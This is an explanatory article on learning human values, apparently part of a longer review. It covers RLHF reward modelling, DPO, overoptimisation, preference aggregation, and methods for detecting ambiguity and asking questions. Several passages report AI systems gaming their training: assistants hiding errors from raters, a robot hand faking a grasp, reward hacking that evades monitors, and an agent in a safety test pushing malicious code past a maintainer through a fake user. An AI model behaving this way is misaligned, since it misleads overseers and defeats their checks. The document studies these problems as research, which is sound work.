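1. A policy produces pairs of outputs, such as video clips or answers to a question, and a person picks the better one in each pair.
2. A learning algorithm looks for the reward function r that makes those choices most likely under the formula P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of r, usually with a penalty for moving far from the policy it started with.

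The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a language model gives three answers, A, B and C, to a question. Of 100 raters, 73 prefer A to B, and of another 100, 88 prefer B to C. Solving the formula for the reward gaps gives ln(73/27) ≈ 1 between A and B and ln(88/12) ≈ 2 between B and C. With r(C) set to 0, r(B) is 2 and r(A) is 3. The reward model predicts that 95% of raters would prefer A to C, although no rater compared the two.

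The penalty in the third step is usually τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Answer | Reward | Starting policy | After training, τ = 1 | After training, τ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10% | 42% | 87% |
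| B | 2 | 30% | 46% | 13% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 12% | under 0.1% |

A weaker penalty pushes the policy harder towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this procedure works with large neural networks. They describe the procedure as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences.

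"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested reward learning from comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The model of human choices assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

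With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

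One failure especially relevant to value loading came from a test in which a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of people. When the program made them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys went on endlessly. The early comparisons covered only the play of an untrained agent, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

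Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a research agenda based on reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). For tasks that people can't judge unaided, they mainly propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

### How the method reached language models

Comparisons suit language models because people can compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarising, answering questions and general assistance among the uses that researchers had found by then. To build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, developers first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people, then trained a reward model on comparisons and optimised the language model against it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*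 (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and leaves the reward function implicit in the policy. The table shows why this is possible. With τ at 1, training multiplied the probability of A by 4.16 and the probability of B by 1.53. The first factor is 2.72 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which equals r(A) − r(B). Reward differences can therefore be calculated from the old and new policies. DPO replaces r(A) − r(B) in the comparison formula with an expression in terms of these policies and fits the new policy directly to people's choices.

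### Comparisons and MIRI's labelled outcomes

RLHF resembles the inductive value learning that Soares described in 2015, in which people label outcomes by how good they are. But Soares's labels described states of the world, so the machine had to find the things they referred to in its own world-model. In RLHF, people judge something they have just seen, such as a clip or a paragraph, and the reward model takes the same clip or paragraph as its input. Engineers can therefore train the reward model without solving ontology identification, but it learns only to predict what people will approve of when they see it.

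RLHF also usually drops the uncertainty about the goal that agents have in assistance games. The reward model is typically a single function with no probability distribution over alternatives, so the off-switch argument gives a policy trained to maximise it no reason to defer.

Soares had rejected the simpler idea of letting users reward the machine directly, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent system to behave as intended only until it could take control of its reward channel. A reward model makes the channel harder to take over, since no person presses a button, but the policy can still get more reward by influencing what raters see.

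### The friend in hiding

Soares's example of the friend in hiding shows how this could happen. Suppose the operator compares a record of a machine that saved the friend with a record of one that abandoned the friend and lied about it. Both contain the same reassuring report, but the second also contains comforts worth 1, which the machine bought with the savings. An operator who trusts the reports picks the second record 73% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher by 1. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

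A suspicious operator creates a different problem. If the friend's safety is worth 20, and the comforts make the operator think there is more than a 5% chance that the machine has abandoned the friend, the operator prefers the first record. But a reward model trained on that preference also penalises a machine that saved the friend and found the money honestly elsewhere.

Lang and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, proved a general result about such cases. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores the belief and learns how good things look. For any policy,

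apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If no policy both looks best to the rater and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is best. It must therefore increase the rater's overestimates, reduce the rater's underestimates, or do both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It doesn't assume intent to deceive, because it concerns only which behaviour scores best.

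Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log.

- The assistant can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who rarely suspects the second teaches the assistant to hide errors.
- A successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the rater dislikes reading. A rater who distrusts silence teaches the assistant to produce long logs.

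In simulations, the level of suspicion at which the assistant changed its behaviour matched the theory exactly in the first example and almost exactly in the second.

Some evidence also comes from real raters. Gao and colleagues recall that in 2017 a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it had grasped a ball. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found deceptive behaviour when evaluators had limited time or information.

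An obvious remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the rater can see and will conclude from it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these to luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But sometimes even a perfect model of the rater isn't enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so comparisons can't show how the rater values each case separately. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for success with hidden errors fits the data as well as the true one. The remedy also requires knowing every rater's beliefs, and the analysis optimistically assumes that raters are otherwise Boltzmann rational. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same judgements.

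So the "do what I mean" problem that Soares raised in 2015 applies to the method developers later adopted. Giving raters more information would reduce the problem, but doing so gets harder as models take on longer tasks that people have less time to check.

### Why a score stops tracking what it measures

Even if raters see everything, the reward model only estimates their preferences, and strong optimisation exploits the model's errors. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

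Random error alone causes part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise with the same standard deviation, and a program keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, that answer's score is about 4.6 above average, but its true quality is only about 2.3 above average, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. Choosing among more answers still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score.

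For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. A policy optimized hard against this reward model then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, and at those lengths, extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

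They measured the effect in language models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

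- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly errors overtake it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

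Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping training early. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

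Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best it can do is pick the best response it has data on, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

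σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of log M. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also shows how far to optimize the policy, since K should grow with log M. Beyond that point, the data provide no further guidance, and the policy may start to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gain achieved. A curve proportional to log M fitted almost as well in some tests, but curves proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

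Both studies used a model instead of people to supply the labels. They therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how well the labels reflect what people want. In the friend example, a reward model could match its labels perfectly and still give the betrayal the higher score.

### Models that game their grading

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

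In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports his reasoning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they grow more complex. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the maintainer stood in its way, the agent used a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

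In this incident, an agent treated human judgement as an obstacle. Other evidence makes it plausible that training on graded tasks caused the behaviour, though the incident itself doesn't show this. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers still report reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, in their own documents on recent frontier models. In much of this training, the score comes from a test or an automated judge instead of a model of human preferences, but the policy has the same incentive.

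Developers can add a monitor that penalises any cheating it detects, but this may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating the monitors missed.

Cheating by AI models may be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news for users, but a fall in detected cheating is weaker evidence of improvement if developers trained the models against similar detectors. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for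 the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### One reward function for many raters

Soares asked how a machine should resolve conflicts between people's preferences, and whether children, animals and future people should count. He left these questions to philosophy. RLHF settles them without anyone having to decide, because it counts only the raters' preferences and fits a single reward function to all their choices.

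The result can differ considerably from what a thoughtful designer would choose. Suppose a language model can answer a question about a medicine with or without a safety warning. For 90% of raters the warning is a slight nuisance, and leaving it out is worth 0.5. The other 10% have a condition that makes the medicine dangerous, so for them leaving it out is worth −20. Under the comparison formula, the first group chooses the answer without the warning 62% of the time, and the second group almost never does. The answer without the warning therefore wins 56% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But its average value is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.55, much worse than the value of 0 for including the warning.

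The reward model gets this wrong because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. The Boltzmann formula can recover strength from how often one person wavers, but this fails when the data mix different people. The rater's medical condition is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues called "hidden context" in 2023. Lang and colleagues describe that work as examining what RLHF learns when the algorithm lacks relevant information, such as who the rater is. If the reward model's input included who had the condition, it could learn to recommend the warning for them and leave it out for everyone else.

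With more than two answers, majority preferences may not form a ranking at all. Suppose three raters rank three answers like this:

- X, then Y, then Z
- Y, then Z, then X
- Z, then X, then Y

If two of three annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, no reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). The best fit gives X, Y and Z the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

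This is a Condorcet cycle, which voting theorists have studied for centuries. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. It also proves that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible responses grows.

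The second result assumes that each rater builds a ranking by picking responses at random, one at a time, with more heavily weighted responses more likely to come early. Every ranking therefore has some chance of appearing. Real raters agree much more than this, since hardly anyone prefers gibberish to a correct answer. A cycle among mediocre answers would also do little harm to a policy that gives only the best one. But Liu and colleagues show that, if the weights stay within fixed limits, a large set of responses usually contains no answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, even when one ranking is much likelier than the rest. With three raters, the chance of such an answer existing shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. This seems a more realistic worry for questions of opinion, where many good answers are possible, than for questions of fact.

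When there is no such winner, a policy that fully optimises a reward model still tends to settle on one answer. Liu and colleagues discuss an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which estimates how often people prefer each answer to each of the others instead of assigning scores. Two language models then compete to produce the answer that people prefer. In the example with X, Y and Z, neither model can do better than giving each answer a third of the time, so every rater's favourite sometimes appears. But this method also follows majorities. In the medicine example, 56% of comparisons favour leaving out the warning, so both models would always leave it out.

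## Noticing ambiguity in the data and asking about it

A reward model gives every output a score, even an output unlike anything its raters compared. If the winning answer was always both longer and more complete, the data fit a preference for either length or completeness, and the score doesn't show which one the model has learned. MIRI used the term "inductive ambiguity" for a dimension along which the training data don't determine how to generalise. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI asked how a machine could find these ambiguities and question its operators about them before acting.

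### Tanks, coins and animatronics

The usual illustration is a parable. In Soares's version, researchers train a classifier to recognise photographs of tanks hidden in woods. It does very well on photographs they held back for testing but fails on new ones, because they had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions going back to 1992, this probably never happened. The versions contradict one another, nobody has found a primary source, and the story may have grown out of a question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

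This failure happens in practice. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then it does badly on untreated patients. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents still ran to the end and missed it.

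For value learning, Soares imagines training data that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, which would lead a machine to build animatronics. The people assembling the data could easily leave out animatronics labelled as bad, because the point seems too obvious. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a program that asks about cases that resemble the earlier training data but differ along the ambiguous dimension. In this example, it might show the operators a smiling animatronic and ask for a label.

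### Refining one concept and noticing another

A machine that asks questions has to choose the question that best narrows down its existing hypotheses. It also has the separate task of noticing dimensions that none of those hypotheses includes.

An article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, shows how a machine could ask questions that only narrow its first guess. Suppose the tank photographs are the sunny ones, and the classifier first guesses that bright pictures are the ones with tanks. To find the exact boundary, it shows the user random pixels at medium brightness. The user doesn't understand what is going on and answers "not a tank", so the classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count. Each answer makes the brightness threshold more precise, but none of the questions tests whether the user meant tanks.

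Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian classifier would avoid this if it had a variable for how much light levels matter. It would then be uncertain about every picture whose label depends on that variable. They add that including the right variables is quite difficult in practice. Dewey's value learner and the robot in CIRL have the same problem, since someone has to supply their candidate reward functions.

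### Knowing what it knows

Suppose for now that the right hypothesis is on the list. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a type of learner, called KWIK after the title, that may decline to answer but may not be wrong. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The environment presents an input, which an adversary may have chosen.
2. The learner either predicts the label or answers "I don't know".
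3. If a prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, the whole run counts as a failure, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a set limit.
4. If the learner answered "I don't know", it sees the correct label, possibly with some noise.

The learner may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times over the whole run.

The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. It makes a prediction when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks for a label when they don't. Taylor and colleagues apply this to a version of the parable with American tanks photographed under cloud and Soviet tanks in sunshine. The user might care about the type of tank or about brightness. These two hypotheses agree about a dark picture of an American tank, so the learner answers, but they disagree about a bright one, so it asks for a label, which eliminates one of them.

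Without noise, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner needs at most |H| − 1 questions to narrow down a set of |H| hypotheses. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. After at most 89 questions, the learner can predict whether any group will fight.

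This guarantee holds even if new inputs look nothing like the old ones. Taylor and colleagues value this because a machine's actions change the inputs it receives. For example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier. Other methods, such as conformal prediction, give weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible labels and can guarantee that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues are concerned with settings where even one error could do great harm.

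A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask a great many questions. Suppose an outcome is good only if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from n possibilities, which is roughly how Yudkowsky's fragility thesis describes human values. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that guesses "bad" whenever it is unsure, and is told about its mistakes, will make at most n + 1 of them. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 possible conditions, the guesser makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about a million questions. The guesser errs only by rejecting good outcomes, so for values of this kind, a machine that errs towards caution is far easier to train than one that is always right.

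The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be true. Suppose a machine considers only "things that smile are good" and "things that laugh are good". Both imply that a smiling, laughing animatronic is good, so the machine builds it without asking. If labels rule out every hypothesis, the machine can infer that the true one was missing from its set. But it sees labels only when its hypotheses disagree, so it may never detect the error.

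*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) dropped the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true, and found that learning can become substantially slower even in simple problems. When the true rule is a weighted sum of d features and there is no noise, d labels are enough. Taylor and colleagues report that without a true hypothesis, the number of labels may grow exponentially with d. They also note that in 2016 efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple cases, such as small finite sets and weighted sums of a few features.

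### Which question to ask first

Unlike a KWIK learner, which asks about whatever input comes up next, an active learner chooses its questions and can choose badly. Soares's machine does this when it asks about wind before it asks about brains.

One way to choose is by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the machine's uncertainty. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the uncertainty is

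H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The other way is by value of information, which compares the best the machine can do after hearing the answer with the best it can do now. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines the expected value of a question q as

Σ P(r | q) × EU\*(r) − EU\*,

where the sum runs over possible answers r, EU\* is the expected utility of the machine's best choice at present, and EU\*(r) is the same quantity after answer r.

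Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to people caring and not caring about wind, and a wrong guess would mean a loss of 0.1. It also assigns a 95% probability to a human-shaped thing being just as valuable without a brain, and a wrong guess about that would mean a loss of 100. If it doesn't ask, it acts on the more likely hypothesis.

| Question | Probabilities | Cost of a wrong guess | Information gain | Expected loss avoided |
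|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does wind matter? | 50/50 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Do brains matter? | 5/95 | 100 | 0.29 bits | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

Information gain puts wind first. Value of information puts brains first, by a factor of 100.

The second ranking is right, but it depends on the cost column. If the machine estimated the cost of a mistake about brains at only 0.01, asking about them would be worth 0.0005 and wind would come first again. The machine therefore needs a rough idea of what matters before it can choose sensible questions about it. It also needs to consider alternatives to asking. If including a brain unnecessarily would cost only 1, the machine's best choice without asking would be to include brains, at an expected cost of 0.95, so the question would be worth only 0.95.

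*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a method that needs less prior knowledge, using only upper and lower bounds on each reward. It finds the largest regret the machine's current policy could have, and asks yes-or-no questions that tighten the bounds responsible for it. A question about a reward that affects neither the current policy nor the policy that could outperform it by the most can't reduce this regret, so the sandwich robot would never ask about a garden that no route passes through. But someone still has to set the original bounds, and if those for brains are narrow and close to zero, the machine won't ask about brains.

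Regret can also do better than information gain in practice. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), simulated robots that chose questions by regret converged faster than those that chose by entropy, the uncertainty measure above, and the regret-based questions were easier for users to answer.

People's mistakes also affect the choice of question. When answers are Boltzmann-rational, a question's information gain is the machine's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward function. Suppose two equally likely reward functions disagree about which of two clips is better. If the clips differ in value by 3 under either function and β is 1, the person picks the better clip 95% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.7 bits of information. If they differ by only 0.2, the answer is nearly random and provides less than 0.01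 bits.

An earlier method, volume removal, didn't account for this difference and selected questions whose answers were sure to remove a lot of weight from the hypotheses. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that showing the person identical clips is an optimal question by this standard. Either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in every comparison.

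### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A programmer who writes a reward function has usually thought about only some of the situations the machine will meet. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the machine should treat the written function as evidence about the true one. In their example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function doesn't cover.

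The robot assumes that Alice chose her function because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. If w̃ is the list of weights she wrote and w is a candidate for the true weights, the assumption is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows w̃ on the test maps. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. To get probabilities, the robot divides by the total over all the functions Alice could have written, and then applies Bayes' rule.

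The function Alice wrote is evidence about grass. If she didn't mind grass, she would have had little reason to write a function that sends the robot on detours round it. But the lava count on the test maps is zero under every function she could have written. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the probability of what she wrote, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

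Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the sandwich robot finds a strip of lava across its shortcut, and its prior gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is then worth −1, 9 or 19. The average is 9, which beats the path's 8.1, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot score each plan by the lowest reward it gets under any reward function sampled from the robot's beliefs. The shortcut then scores −1, so the robot takes the path.

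They tested this in simulation on maps that were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often didn't. A related test gave the robot two sensors that had always agreed during training. On the new maps, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected, because the training maps couldn't show which sensor Alice's reward depended on.

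In a harder version, nobody had defined a feature for lava. The robot saw each square as 50 numbers, and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unusual numbers and the training data hadn't settled how to weight them. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target and discarded the information that could have revealed the mistake.

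Inverse reward design is a partial answer to the question in MIRI's agenda. The neglected dimensions are those on which the evidence doesn't change the machine's beliefs. But the machine can find a dimension neglected only if the feature map φ includes it, at least implicitly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives terrain as colour values. A weighted sum of red, green and blue probably can't express the true reward, so the method would fail. The feature map also has to stay fixed, but a machine that learns more about the world may replace its features.

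The method also can't distinguish bad surprises from good ones. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot's remaining uncertainty to be most useful for asking the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursues this idea. The problem with wind and brains then comes back, because the robot is equally uncertain about every feature missing from the test maps.

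### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

Exact Bayesian calculations are rarely possible for neural networks, so researchers often use an ensemble instead, a group of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the models' scores differ, the data are presumably ambiguous.

An ensemble of reward models can help choose which comparisons to ask a person for. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches a fixed collection of recorded behaviour for the pair of clips on which the models' predictions differ most, or whose label would give the most information, and asks a person to compare them. An ensemble can also make training more cautious. If three models score a long answer 6, 5 and 1 and a short one 3, 3 and 3, the long answer has the higher average, but a policy trained on the lowest score would give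 the short one.

This works only if the models make different mistakes. If longer answers won every comparison in the data, all three models may learn to reward length and give a rambling answer the same high score, and their agreement would look like certainty.

Lee and colleagues measured this effect with pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The test pictures also included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Each method's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. An ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using a few extra labels to pick the better network raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

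### Producing several generalisations on purpose

The Arbital article suggests telling a learner to set aside the concept it has found and look for another. *Diversify and Disambiguate* does something similar by training one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads must fit the labelled pictures. On a separate set of unlabelled pictures, a penalty pushes them towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer tells you as little as possible about the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work, because both heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers.

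The program then asks a person to label the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right. This method scored 82.4% on the bird pictures. With four labels, it outperformed two methods that adjust an ordinary network using 128. On tumour images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. It did less well on celebrity photographs in which the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the label. It scored 55% on the worst group there, while a rival method that used extra labels to tune its settings reached 81%.

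The method needs unlabelled examples that have one feature without the other. For Soares's problem, the data would have to include pictures of smiling animatronics, but nobody would have to realise that they needed a label. This requirement is easier to meet, but the data would still leave out things that a superintelligent machine might later invent.

Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that once defined it no longer occur together. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes images of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". Once an AI can change the captions, it has to work out whether it was rewarded for the smiles or the text. His group built a benchmark in which the program should produce both interpretations.

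Armstrong also explains why unlabelled data matter so much. In one example, each training image shows one digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit predicts the label equally well, so there are hundreds of possible generalisations. New unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Images that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would point to different features. Armstrong says that counting only two candidates is a human judgement about which features are important.

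In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a proprietary algorithm of this kind to the game with the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then give the agent a single bit of information by choosing between two pictures, each showing success under one candidate.

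| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates, without asking | 65.4% |
| Asks which candidate is right | 71.7% |

The standard agent did barely better than one that always moves right. In one level it kept jumping against the far wall while the coin lay behind it, whereas the agent that had asked went back for the coin. The agent that pursued both goals without asking improved on standard training half as much as the one that asked. Pursuing both works here because the goals rarely conflict. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the algorithm could scale to a full solution of the problem. One game with a single known ambiguity is weak evidence for that, and because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how it would handle hundreds of ambiguities.

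### Language models that could ask but don't

Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital article. He argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new example, and that the hard part would then be getting the machine to care about people's preferences on when to ask. Language models make such prediction plausible, since they are trained on a great deal of text about what people value and can presumably tell that people care more about brains than about breezes.

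Recent experiments support Christiano on this point. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous, but when they simply had to respond, they overwhelmingly chose one interpretation and answered. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar results from other tests. In one, ten language models all asked too rarely, and the bias grew as conversations got longer. In another, agents using software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

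*AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. It ran them in several harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and its user. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5–10.7% of runs on average in most harnesses, and in 26.6% in one. Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model. *AM-Bench* estimates that resolving gaps in the context would raise the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

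Making a model ask more questions isn't enough to solve the problem. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested several strategies with simulated users. On one set of ambiguous questions, a strategy built around clarification cut the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28. But conversations became more than twice as long, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The average number of repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and of irrelevant ones from 0.02 to 0.91. A more selective strategy reduced incorrect assumptions only to 0.68, but it barely lengthened the conversations and raised accuracy to 64.7%.

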